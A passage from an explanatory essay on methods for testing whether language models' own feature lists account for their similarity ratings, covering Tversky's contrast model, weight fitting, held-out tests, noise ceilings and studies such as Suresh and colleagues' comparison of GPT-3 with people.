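The negative numbers are not a problem, because only the order and relative spacing of the predictions matter. With equal weights, the sparrow and the penguin should be the most similar pair. Suppose the model rates the sparrow and the bat highest instead. The equal-we -weight prediction is then wrong, but the experimenter can still make the lists match the model's top rating by deciding that flight matters more. Any weight above 2 on "flies" puts the sparrow and the bat first.

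Matching the ratings by adjusting the weights is easy, because there are six features, each with its own weight, and only three ratings. If the experimenter allows negative weights, some set of weights will match any three ratings exactly. The contrast model doesn't allow them, so it can never make the penguin and the bat the most similar pair, because the only feature they share is wings, which the sparrow also has. If the language model rated that pair highest, either the lists or the contrast model would have to be wrong. But if the two highest-rated pairs both include the sparrow, some choice of weights will reproduce their order.

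Larger studies can have the same problem. GPT-3's 580 features, for example, outnumber the 435 pairs of items.

### Where the weights come from

One way to avoid this is to ask the model for its feature weights before comparing anything with its ratings. The experimenter asks, in a separate context, how much each feature counts when judging how alike two animals are. If the model had given flight three times the weight of any other feature, the formula would have put the three pairs in the right order without any adjustment. The question has to come first because an experimenter who already knows which weights would work can keep rewording it until the model gives those weights.

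Conde and colleagues warn that a model asked how it reached an answer may give a textbook account of what it ought to consider. The stated weights are therefore only a hypothesis about how the model produces its ratings. Even if they predict the ratings well, confirming them requires a counterfactual test.

The experimenter can also derive weights from the lists. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, from a bus to a raft, and another 48 rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. The numbers of shared and distinctive features together correlated with the ratings at 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he took into account how many people had mentioned each feature and gave shared features less weight if many vehicles had them. It reached 0.94 when he derived the weights from the similarity ratings themselves.

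The three scores, as r², are 0.52, 0.76 and 0.88. The 0.76 is the most impressive, because only the balance between shared and distinctive features came from the ratings. It is also well above the scores for people's descriptions of photographs, though a set that includes both an elevator and a sled is fairly varied. The 0.88 measures how well the method reproduces ratings it has already used. Tversky pointed out that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, not because it has much effect on similarity. The same could be true of a feature that a model lists in all five runs.

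### Testing on new items

If the experimenter fits weights to the ratings, they should test the formula on items that weren't used in the fitting. Setting aside some of the pairs isn't enough. If the test pair is sparrow and penguin, the weights may still have been fitted to sparrow and bat, sparrow and duck, and so on. When the model rates the sparrow as similar to most things, the fitting can account for this by giving a weight to some feature that only the sparrow has. That would improve the prediction without showing that the feature matters for any other animal.

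With 30 items, an experimenter could hold out six and fit the weights to the 276 pairs among the other 24. The 15 pairs among the held-out items give the strictest test. The 144 pairs that combine a held-out item with one used in the fit give a slightly easier test. The experimenter could repeat this five times, with a different six each time, so that every item is held out once.

When there are more features than ratings, ordinary regression has no unique solution, because many sets of weights fit equally well. Penalised regression chooses among them by making large weights costly. In the most common form, ridge regression, the computer finds the weights w that minimise

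Σ(rating − prediction)² + λΣw²

The number λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. If λ is 0, there is no penalty and the weights are those that best fit the data. If it is very large, all the weights shrink towards 0. The experimenter picks the λ that predicts best within the fitting data, without using the new items. Another form of penalty, the lasso, is based on the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly 0, much as Zeigenfuse and Lee's method switched features off.

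Penalised regression makes the predictions more reliable, but the individual weights remain hard to interpret. If all the birds in a set have feathers and beaks and lay eggs, and no other animal in the set has any of these features, the experimenter can't tell from the ratings which of the three matters. Ridge regression will divide the weight among them, and the lasso may pick one more or less arbitrarily. A model's report that it relies on feathers could therefore be right even if the lasso has put all the weight on beaks. To compare stated weights with fitted ones, the experimenter needs items that separate the features, such as turtles, which have beaks and lay eggs but have no feathers, and egg-laying snakes, which have neither beaks nor feathers.

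### Whether the agreement could be luck

The 435 pairs are not independent, because each of the 30 items appears in 29 of them. If the model represents newts oddly, all 29 ratings that involve newts will be affected. The usual formulas for statistical significance assume independent observations, so they make the correlation seem more certain than it is. De Deyne noted the same problem with the sets of three words and calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping (drawing many new samples from the data and seeing how much the result varies). For ratings of pairs, the bootstrap should sample items, along with all their pairs, to preserve the dependence.

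A permutation test handles the dependence in a similar way. The experimenter shuffles the feature lists among the items, so that the sparrow might get the bat's list and the bat the penguin's, and recomputes all the predictions. After doing this thousands of times, the experimenter counts how often the shuffled lists agree with the ratings at least as well as the real ones did. Since each list moves as a whole, the shuffled data have the same dependence between pairs as the real data. If the formula has fitted weights, they need refitting after every shuffle. Three animals can never be enough for this test, because there are only six ways to assign three lists, and a random assignment has a one in six chance of matching the order of the ratings perfectly.

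In a set of tools and reptiles, the feature lists should be shuffled only within each category. If a hammer can get a crocodile's features, the real lists will match the ratings better than nearly all the shuffled ones simply because they separate tools from reptiles.

Even a significant result can be hard to judge without a noise ceiling, such as the rate at which people agree with one another. Suresh and colleagues built a map of their 30 items from people's triplet judgements, and it predicted 75 percent of the choices they had set aside. People agreed with one another on about 75 percent of choices, so the map had little room for improvement.

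For people, the ceiling comes from how much raters agree, or from how much one person's ratings vary from one occasion to the next. De Deyne's repeated GPT-4 ratings, at temperature 0, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. This shows only that the software gives nearly the same ratings when the same question is repeated. The model might not still rate sparrow and bat as 4 if the question were slightly different, so the correlation doesn't establish that a perfect set of features could explain almost all the variation in the ratings.

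A more useful ceiling comes from varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the phrasing of the question. An experimenter could write ten versions of the question, average the ratings from five of them, average the ratings from the other five, and correlate the two averages. If the correlation is 0.8, a standard correction puts the reliability of all ten together at about 0.89. This is roughly the highest r² possible when predicting the ten-version average from any set of features. An r² of 0.6 would then be about two thirds of the maximum.

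### What to compare the lists with

The model's own lists may predict its ratings well only because they contain common knowledge about animals. An experimenter can test this by putting other predictors through the same procedure.

The simplest baseline is category membership, which predicts one similarity for pairs in the same category and another for all other pairs. If the feature lists predict the model's ratings no better than this baseline, their extra detail doesn't improve the prediction.

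Text embeddings help to test whether the lists and the ratings both merely reflect which words occur in similar texts. If the features get fitted weights, the embeddings should too. Otherwise, the features may predict the ratings better for that reason alone. De Deyne cites a study by Richie and Bhatia in which embeddings correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.53 without fitted weights and at 0.73 with weights fitted for each category.

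The strictest test compares a model's own lists with lists written by people or another model. If Gemini's lists predict Claude's ratings as well as Claude's own lists do, the features may still be predictive, but we have learned nothing specific to Claude from its lists. Large models can state many of the same facts about penguins, so a model's own lists may have only a small advantage, which could take many items to detect.

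Choosing comparisons on which the rival predictors disagree helps show which is more accurate. Suresh and colleagues tested NOVA's completed table against people's raw feature lists on 1,424 triplets for which the two made opposite predictions. For example, the completed table places an accordion closer to a flute than to a geyser, while the raw lists place it closer to the geyser. The majority choice among 31 participants matched the completed table on 86 percent of the triplets. FastText, a system of word embeddings, matched the majority on 60 percent.

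These percentages show which predictor is better, but they don't measure how good any of them is on ordinary triplets, because the researchers deliberately looked for the largest disagreements. A list that puts an accordion next to a geyser probably has too few features. But random triplets would have included many on which all the predictors agree, and these would have taken up participants' time without helping to decide between the predictors.

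### Learning the features from data

If the lists predict the ratings badly, the features or the contrast model may be wrong, a difficulty Tversky described. One way to tell which is to keep the contrast model and let a computer find the features that suit it best. Doumbouya and colleagues' Tversky neural networks can do this.

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their numbers, which is awkward for the contrast model because an item either has a feature or lacks it. Doumbouya and colleagues represent items and features as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The network multiplies an item's vector by a feature's vector position by position and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the item has the feature, and the total is the feature's strength. For example, if the sparrow is (2, 1), the penguin is (2, −1) and a feature is (0, 1), the sparrow has the feature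 with a strength of 1, and the penguin lacks it because its total is −1.

For each feature that both items have, the network combines the two strengths, for instance by multiplying them, and adds up the results to get f(A∩B). It gets f(A−B) by adding up the strengths of the features that only the first item has. Training then adjusts the feature vectors along with θ, α and β.

The researchers tested the method on images and text, not on similarity ratings. They replaced the last layer of an existing image-recognition network and trained only that layer to identify bird species. Accuracy was 44.9 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for a standard layer. When they trained the whole network, the advantage shrank to 0.1 percentage points (83.7 percent against 83.6). A version of GPT-2 that used the method and was trained from scratch had about a third fewer adjustable numbers than the standard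 design and predicted text somewhat better. In one comparison that started from the released GPT-2, the method did slightly worse. In the trained networks, α was larger than β, as Tversky had proposed for people.

To apply this to similarity, an experimenter could start from text embeddings of the items and train the network to reproduce the model's ratings. If the learned features predicted the ratings of new items well and the listed features did not, the contrast model would be adequate and the lists would be the likely problem. If both predicted poorly, the contrast model would be more doubtful, although a few hundred ratings may be too few to learn from. The experimenter would also have to find the number of features by trial and error, and in the researchers' simplest experiments some starting values never led to a solution.

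Learned features are not self-reports, even when they predict a model's ratings perfectly, because an algorithm selects them to fit the ratings and nobody asks the model whether it uses them. They also have no names until a researcher interprets them. A researcher might notice that sparrows, bats and bees share a feature and call it "flies", but the model might have answered "small" if asked what these animals have in common.

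## What happened when models listed features and rated the same items

Suresh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's features account for its similarity judgements. They gave people and GPT-3 three tasks with the same items. The features GPT-3 confirmed were a close match for people's similarity ratings but a poor match for its own. The study dates from 2023, and OpenAI and Google have long since replaced the models it tested.

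### The items and the tasks

The set of 15 tools and 15 reptiles had one broad distinction, between living and nonliving things, and some finer ones, such as the one between snakes and lizards.

*Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans* (Suresh, Padua and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier version of the study, which had feature lists and triplets but no ratings. The human features came from the Leuven database, for which 1,003 Belgian students had each listed features, in Dutch, for six to ten words. The researchers counted a feature as true of an item if at least one of the database's four raters had said it was. The triplet choices came from 18 American online workers, who made 200 each, in English, about twenty years later. For the published version, people also rated how similar the items in each pair were.

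GPT-3's feature lists were mostly sensible, such as a tail and tough skin for the alligator, but included some mistakes, such as wings for the anvil. Checking every item against every feature raised the number of features per item in GPT-3's table from about 26 to about 260.

GPT-3 answered "yes" for 45 percent of the item-feature pairs, which is probably too often. Half the items are tools and half are animals, so a feature that belongs to only one category can be true of at most half of them. If every feature were like this, the correct share of "yes" answers would reach 50 percent only if every animal had every animal feature and every tool had every tool feature. Some features, such as being small, apply to both categories, but many others, such as having a shell, apply to only a few items.

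GPT-3 judged the same triplets as the human participants, choosing which of two items was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers also tested two of Google's open models, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, and both sometimes failed on very easy triplets. Asked whether an alligator or a spanner was more similar to a shovel, both chose the alligator. Flan-UL2 also chose a toad over a chisel as more similar to a paint brush, and it answered "Dangerous" when the options were a caiman and a crocodile.

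### Turning the answers into maps

A table of features and a set of triplet choices are hard to compare directly, so the researchers turned the answers from each task into a map. Each map places the 30 items in three dimensions, with similar items close together.

For the features, they first calculated the similarity of each pair as a cosine. When every feature is either present or absent, the formula is

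cos(a,b) = |A∩B| / √(|A| × |B|)

The numerator is the number of features the two items share, and |A| and |B| are the number each item has. In the earlier example, the sparrow and the penguin had four features each and shared three, which gives 3/√16 = 0.75. The bat had three features and shared two with the sparrow, which gives 2/√12, or about 0.58. Every feature counts equally, so this rule is less flexible than the contrast model with fitted weights.

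To compare two maps, a computer moves, rotates and resizes one of them until its items lie as close as possible to the same items on the other. The result is the squared Procrustes correlation, which the researchers call structure coherence. If both maps start with the same centre and the same overall spread, scaled to 1, then

r² = 1 − (the smallest possible sum of squared gaps between matching items)

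A value of 1 means that the maps have the same shape, and a value near 0 means that one map is almost no help in predicting the other. Like an ordinary r², the value is the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for, and it is the same in both directions.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
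| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

People's answers were fairly consistent across the three tasks, although ratings and triplets, which both ask about similarity directly, agreed least. In GPT-3, features and triplets agreed as well as people's ratings and triplets did. The ratings agreed with neither. Suresh and colleagues also compared each of GPT-3's maps with each of the human ones:

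| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's verified features explained 89 percent of the variation in people's ratings but less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own ratings. People's own features explained slightly less of the variation in people's ratings (84 percent), though with only 30 items that difference may be chance.

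The features GPT-3 listed explained people's similarity ratings very well but explained GPT-3's own ratings poorly. A researcher without GPT-3's ratings would have seen only the first result and concluded that the features were an excellent account of similarity.

The cosine weights all features equally, so "is a reptile" counts no more than "can be green". Fitting the weights to GPT-3's ratings would have improved the match, so the low score is not an upper limit on what its features could explain. But the researchers used the same equal weights for people, whose features and ratings matched at 0.84.

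### How much comes from two categories

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because the items come from two very different categories. A random triplet from this set has a 52 percent chance of containing exactly one option from the target's category. If people always chose that option when there was one and guessed otherwise, a map that only separated tools from reptiles would predict about 76 percent of their choices. The actual map predicted 75 percent of the human choices that the researchers had set aside, and GPT-3's map predicted 78 percent of GPT-3's. These accuracies therefore don't show that people do better than guessing when they compare a cobra with a snake and a tortoise, though they presumably do.

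The split between tools and reptiles can also produce high coherence. If it accounts for 90 percent of the spread in each of two maps, the coherence will be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even if the arrangements within each category are completely unrelated. The human score of 0.96 may therefore show mainly that people distinguish tools from reptiles in both tasks. In the earlier version, the human maps separated the two categories strongly but the subtypes comparatively little.

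GPT-3's tendency to answer "yes" may have helped its features match the human maps. A model that accepts most animal features for every animal and most tool features for every tool will miss many of the differences between a turtle and a snake, but it will clearly separate animals from tools.

This makes the low scores for GPT-3's ratings more surprising. Suppose the split between living and nonliving things accounts for 80 percent of the spread in the map of people's triplets. With a coherence of only 0.14, the split can account for at most about 18 percent of the spread in the map of GPT-3's ratings. Suresh and colleagues report that most of their maps separated living from nonliving things, and they single out Flan-T5 XXL's ratings as a failure, so GPT-3's ratings may have separated them a little. But they can't have done so nearly as clearly as its features and triplets did. GPT-3 evidently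 had the information to tell a hammer from a crocodile, but somehow this information had little effect on its ratings.

### A missing core or a poor question

Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual "core". They cite theories of human memory in which people have a common store of knowledge that changes little from one task to another. Under these theories, a person uses the same knowledge of crocodiles to list their features and to compare them with lizards. GPT-3 instead represents each word by combining information from the surrounding text. They argue that it is unclear whether a word has any meaning in the model apart from its context, so the model may organise the same items differently when the prompt changes.

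The hypothesis that changing the prompt reorganises the model's concepts is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the ratings did so much worse than the triplets. The feature and triplet prompts differ at least as much as the triplet and rating prompts, which are both about similarity. If changing the prompt were enough to reorganise the concepts, features and triplets should disagree badly too, but they agreed at 0.72, and both matched the human maps well.

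The alternative explanation is that GPT-3 had fairly stable information about the items but the rating prompt elicited it poorly. Someone who knows a city well may be bad at estimating distances in kilometres but still know which of two shops is nearer. Triplets likewise require only a comparison.

The prompt did have some problems. People rated similarity on a scale of 1 to 7, but the models also got a label for each number, and the labels seemed to mix degrees of similarity with degrees of confidence. A 2 meant "very dissimilar" and a 6 "very similar", but a 3 meant "likely dissimilar" and a 5 "likely similar". No number clearly fits a confident judgement that two lizards are somewhat similar. The model also had to give the number immediately, and the paper mentions no repeated ratings to average.

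### Whether GPT models could use a rating scale

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had much more success with ratings. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. The models received only text, with colours given as hex codes and pitches as frequencies in hertz. Each prompt included three example pairs with human similarity scores. The researchers collected ten ratings for each pair at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged them.

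The correlations with human data were highest for pitch (0.92 for GPT-4), loudness (0.89 for GPT-3.5) and colour (0.89 for GPT-4), and all three models exceeded 0.6 in these domains. The highest correlations were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and instrument sounds (0.42). For two domains, the researchers could also correlate one half of the human data with the other half, which gave 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 therefore matched the human averages in these two domains about as well as could be expected.

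The ratings had recognisable structure too. Listeners in Western cultures tend to hear notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings for pitch rose at that interval. A map of GPT-4's similarity ratings for colours reproduced the colour wheel.

So even GPT-3 could produce useful similarity numbers under the right conditions. We can't tell which conditions mattered, because the study differed from the one on tools and reptiles in several ways at once. It used worked examples, averages and a different scale. It also used pitches and loudness levels, which are already numbers, so a model can judge their similarity fairly well by checking how far apart they are, which it can't do for a chisel and an oilcan.

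GPT-4 also explained some of its ratings, mentioning octaves and frequency ratios for pitch and hue and brightness for colour. These properties fit the maps, but Marjieh and colleagues did not test whether they determined the ratings. A model trained on text about music theory could give the same explanation for ratings it had produced in some other way.

Suresh and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that language models lack much of what people learn by seeing and touching things. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour. Missing sensory knowledge would also explain a difference between GPT-3 and people more easily than a difference between two of GPT-3's own tasks.

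### Random error and weak models

The older models did less well at rating objects, which are closer to tools and reptiles. Ogg et al. (2024) had models rate the similarity of pairs of object words. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's, but the correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.46. A longer account of this work, *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also reports 0.74 for GPT-4o. GloVe, an older system of word embeddings, reached 0.64, well above GPT-3.5.

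Random variation was not the main cause of GPT-3.5's poor result. When the researchers repeated its ratings, the two sets correlated at 0.88, so the model was fairly consistent, but its ratings were often unlike people's. If GPT-3 was similarly consistent, averaging ten of its ratings for each pair of tools or reptiles would have helped only a little.

If GPT-3's ratings varied much more than GPT-3.5's, averaging could have raised the noise ceiling a lot. But each item's position on a map depends on 29 ratings, which already averages out some of the random error. The remaining error would have to be very large to reduce the coherence with people's triplets to 0.14.

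A consistent error seems more likely. For example, GPT-3 may have used only a few of the numbers, or responded to the labels instead of the items. This would still be a fault in the measurement, but repeating the question wouldn't have fixed it. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o doesn't show whether the fault lay in the measurement or in the concepts, since a better model may both follow instructions better and know more about objects.

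### What happened when models reasoned first

Suresh and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out some reasoning before it answers. This should help if the problem was having to give a number immediately.

Chain-of-thought prompting made the models' maps more like people's, which suggests that the original prompts had failed to elicit some of the models' knowledge. But agreement between a model's own tasks improved for only some of the models, and it never approached the human level. This is the best evidence in the study that something more than a bad rating prompt was wrong. It isn't conclusive, since the researchers used chain-of-thought with only some of the models, and models of that period often reasoned badly.

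### The two versions of the study

The results changed between versions of the study, which is another reason to be careful about the missing core. In the earlier version, GPT-3's triplets accounted for less than half of the variation in its own verified features, and less than half in the human maps. In the published version, the same comparisons give 0.72 with its own features and 0.80 or more with people's triplets and features.

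Both versions have 580 features, 7,845 "yes" answers and 78 percent accuracy for the triplet map, so the researchers probably analysed the same data differently, although they may also have used a different release of GPT-3. The human score for features and triplets also changed, from 0.90 to 0.96. The published conclusion is still that maps from GPT-3's triplets did not match people's features well, which fits the old numbers better than the new ones.

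With the old numbers, two quite different tasks gave conflicting pictures of the model's concepts, as we would expect if it had no core. With the new ones, most of the conflict involves only the rating task, which had a questionable prompt. A problem with the ratings therefore seems more likely to explain most of the result, though GPT-3's 0.72 for features and triplets is still well below the human 0.96.

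We could distinguish the two explanations better by asking for the ratings in several ways, such as with different labels, a scale from 0 to 100, and a few worked examples. If the ratings agreed with one another but not with the features, the model would have a consistent way of rating that its features didn't capture. If the ratings disagreed with one another, there would be no single set of ratings for the features to explain. Using more than two categories would also help.

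The features GPT-3 listed did not account for its ratings in this study, whichever explanation is right. The explanations differ on whether better questions would have produced ratings that the features could predict.

### Why predicting people's judgements is not enough

Suresh and colleagues published the NOVA collection of features in *Topics in Cognitive Science* in April 2026, after a 2025 preprint. Its completed table predicted people's choices in triplets much better than people's raw feature lists did. This result is easy to misread as evidence that language models have become good at explaining similarity with features.

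Suresh and colleagues had fifty online workers list the features, and the models only judged which other objects had them. The researchers also had 556 people judge 10,545 combinations of object and feature, and when they scored the models, they left out the roughly 40 percent on which people disagreed. We therefore know less about how the models handle uncertain cases, such as the researchers' example of whether an alligator has ears.

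No model made similarity judgements in the study, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4o's features would predict GPT-4o's own ratings. A model's answers about features can fit people's ratings very well but its own ratings badly, as happened earlier with GPT-3.

### Newer models

There is no known replication of the three-task comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies cover parts of it, but none compares the features a model lists with the same model's similarity ratings.

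*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) had five models and 20 people rate 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. The larger models arranged the words more like people did, but model size accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in agreement between models and individual people. Ratings on fixed dimensions resemble a verified feature matrix, except that the researchers choose the features and the answers are a matter of degree.

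*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) is more relevant to the question of a core. It used representations of concepts from inside LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, to predict three kinds of human data: similarity judgements, category membership, and ratings of how strongly things have a given feature, across 52 combinations of category and feature. If one set of representations can predict both people's feature ratings and their similarity judgements, the model contains information that could support both tasks. But the researchers extracted this information themselves, and LLaMA might not use it in the same way when asked to list features in one conversation and rate pairs in another.

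There is also some evidence that models and people understand "similar" differently. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, people sometimes chose the more closely associated word, such as "meow" for "cat" or "lint" for "dryer", while the models more often chose a thing of the same type, such as "rat" or "dishwasher". The paper gives only a handful of these examples and treats them as only suggestive. If the pattern holds, features may predict some newer models' choices better than they predict people's, because a cat shares many features with a rat but almost none with a meow.

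A replication with a current model might well find that its features and ratings agree, simply because both have become more like people's. If two measures each have an r² of 0.9 with the same human map, their correlation with each other must be at least

0.9 − √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.8

which gives an r² of at least 0.64. That is already above GPT-3's score for features and ratings, and it requires no connection between the two tasks beyond their resemblance to human judgements. A model could reach it by learning from one set of texts what people say about penguins, and from another how similar people think penguins and sparrows are.

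## Assumptions about human raters that fail for language models

Psychologists developed similarity ratings and feature lists for people, and usually interpret them using assumptions about how people answer. GPT-3's results cast some doubt on the assumption that a rater uses the same stable core of concepts in every task. Psychologists also tend to assume that order effects reveal which item is more prominent, that repeated answers represent a population of raters, that a rating means much the same in any format, and that the features a person lists are the ones that came to mind. All of these assumptions can fail for a language model, but the evidence is much stronger for some failures than for others.

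### What an order effect reveals

If people rate a as more similar to b than b is to a, psychologists who follow Tversky take b to be the more prominent item. The inference comes from the contrast model. The shared features are the same in both orders, so they cancel when we subtract one similarity from the other, which leaves

s(a,b) − s(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

Suppose a is North Korea and b is China, China's distinctive features have a total weight of 6 and North Korea's have 2, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.5. North Korea should then be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, by (0.7 − 0.5) × (6 − 2) = 0.8.

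This prediction depends on α being larger than β. Tversky expected it to be, because someone who judges how similar a is to b naturally focuses on a, so a's distinctive features count for more. A toy train is quite similar to a real train, since the real train has most of the toy's features, but a real train is less similar to a toy train, since it has many features that the toy lacks. An order effect alone can't confirm that α is larger, because if β were larger, the same ratings would imply that North Korea was the more prominent country.

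Researchers therefore need a separate measure of prominence. Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, asked people which country in each of 21 pairs was more prominent. They also found that 66 out of 69 people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20. The ratings were 0.42 higher on average when the less prominent country came first. For North Korea and China, the average was just over 14 with North Korea first and 13.1 with China first. Tversky and Gati expected no asymmetry if people were asked how similar two countries are to each other, because that wording gives them no reason to focus on either country.

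An average difference of 0.42 is small on a 20-point scale, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of animals and countries from 1 to 9, and the order within a pair made almost no difference. When the students rated only animals, the average was 4.88 in both orders. The five country pairs taken from Tversky's list also showed no asymmetry.

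In a second experiment, Aguilar and Medin used 30 pairs, such as zebra and skunk, and asked some participants to list the features that came to mind as they rated each pair. People mentioned more distinctive features of the first item than of the second (57 against 51 per pair, counting all participants), as Tversky's idea about focus would suggest. But the same people's ratings were nearly the same in both orders, so the order affected the features they listed with no visible effect on their ratings.

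Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only when they asked each person to rate a pair in both orders, one straight after the other. The average rating was then 4.22 with the less prominent item first and 3.97 with it second. They concluded that rating asymmetries are generally weak and appear only in limited circumstances.

They also suggested that reversing a comparison may change which shared features people consider. Someone comparing North Korea with China may think of communism, but someone comparing China with North Korea may think of hostility towards the United States. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports examples from ratings of how similar two relationships are. In one, comparing "angry : smile" with "exhausted : run" received an average rating of 4.76, but the reverse received only 2.36. The researchers noted that 25 of their comparisons would be statistically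 significant by chance, which implies about 500 tests. Even so, a difference of 2.4 points with about 50 ratings in each order is hard to explain by chance. It probably has more to do with which relationship people noticed than with how prominent anger is.

### The country pairs with language models

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Tversky and Gati's country pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They tested each model at four temperatures and with three wordings, for a total of 96 settings. They counted a setting as human-like if the ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and did not differ significantly between orders when a single prompt asked for both.

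According to the text of the paper, nine settings met both criteria, but its table lists only eight. Each test of the first criterion was one-sided with a threshold of 0.05, so about five of the 96 would pass by chance even if order had no effect on any model. If the tests were independent, eight or more would pass about 11 percent of the time, and nine or more about 5 percent of the time. They aren't independent, because the same models rated the same countries at several temperatures, so a cluster of lucky results is more likely than these figures suggest. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, and the smallest of 96 p-values would average about 0.01 if chance were the only cause. (The paper doesn't say how many settings met the first criterion alone, which could be more than nine.)

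The eight settings are also spread across the wordings in a way that the contrast model does not predict:

| Wording | Settings tested | Expected by chance on the first criterion | Listed as human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the degree to which a is similar to b | 32 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Is a similar to b? | 32 | 1.6 | 2 |
| How similar are a and b? | 32 | 1.6 | 3 |

The last wording favours neither country, so α should equal β and the order shouldn't matter. It still produced as many "human-like" results as the wording closest to the original study.

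For the second criterion, Uprety and colleagues reasoned that people who see both orders together will give the same rating twice, but Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only in this situation. GPT-4 and both sizes of Llama 3 always gave identical ratings when one prompt asked for both orders. The identical ratings may mean little, since the model writes both scores in one answer and can repeat the first.

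The negative results are weak too. Tversky and Gati averaged 77 ratings for each country pair in each order, while Uprety and colleagues describe no repeated ratings. If the difference between a model's two ratings varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 2, an effect as large as the human one would give a t-value of just under 1 on average. The test needs about 1.7, so most tests would miss the effect. The study therefore doesn't establish that the models' ratings are symmetric, but it gives little reason to think their order effects reveal prominence.

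Order can affect a model for other reasons. GPT-type models process text from left to right, so the representation of the second country can draw on the first, but not vice versa. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, swapping the two options in a triplet had a large effect only on Alibaba's smaller Qwen models.

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) provides a stronger example, in which three models received a respondent's answers to one questionnaire and generated answers to another. The correlation between two questionnaires is the same in either direction for people, but for the models it often depended on which one came first. The difference averaged close to zero across 27 pairs of questionnaires, but it varied from pair to pair and was largest where the human correlation was near zero. If similarity ratings behave the same way, subtracting a constant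 for whichever item comes first won't correct them. Averaging the two orders may work better, since the two simulated correlations often fell on either side of the human value.

### Repeated answers and populations

When 24 people rate a pair of animals, their average estimates what people in general think, and the spread shows how much they disagree. Twenty-four answers from a language model can't be interpreted in the same way, because they all come from one model.

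People's ratings vary because people differ from one another and because each person might answer differently on another day. If the variances from these two sources are σ²₁ and σ²₂, and n people give one rating each, the variance of their average is

(σ²₁ + σ²₂)/n

When an experimenter samples repeatedly from one model with one prompt, σ²₁ is zero, because there is only one rater. Suppose the model rates the similarity of sparrow and penguin as 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. With 100 answers, the average will usually fall within 0.1 of 4.6, but this precision applies only to how this model answers this prompt.

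Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more, but not in the way that different people's answers vary. At temperature T, the probability of each answer is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. Raising T from 1 to 2 therefore changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.55 and 0.45. A person who gives a lot of weight to flight will tend to rate bats as similar to sparrows, eagles and bees. If the experimenter asks a model for each rating in a fresh context, a high rating for bat and sparrow that was sampled by chance doesn't affect its rating for bat and eagle.

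The case for comparing repeated samples with one person's repeated answers is stronger. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which people and GPT-4 judged the probability of the same events several times. For both, the judgements varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near the ends. But almost any noisy answers would show some of this pattern, because an average close to 0 or 1 leaves little room for variation.

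Some researchers try to create different raters by varying the prompt. In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) combined eight surnames with the titles Ms., Mr. and Dr. to make 24 simulated participants, such as Ms. Garcia and Dr. Kim. Each participant rated pairs from a set of 67 words, at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then compared agreement among these participants with agreement among eight people.

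GPT-4's simulated participants agreed with one another too much. None of the models reproduced both the typical level of agreement among people and its range. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the longer account of this work, reports much the same for newer models, which matched individual people only moderately well. Eight people are too few to give a good estimate of how much people differ. A surname and a title also give a model little to work with, as there is no obvious reason for Dr. Olson and Ms. Olson to disagree about pineapples. (The names did have one unintended effect. OpenAI's content filter blocked some questions that combined Kim, Nguyen or Jeanbaptiste with the words pineapple, woman or cow, presumably by mistake.)

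Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested ten open models with 7 billion parameters each, using simulated participants whose identities included race, gender, age, home town and occupation. In one task, participants judged similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers grouped participants who made similar choices and estimated the probability that a population had more than one concept of a word. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

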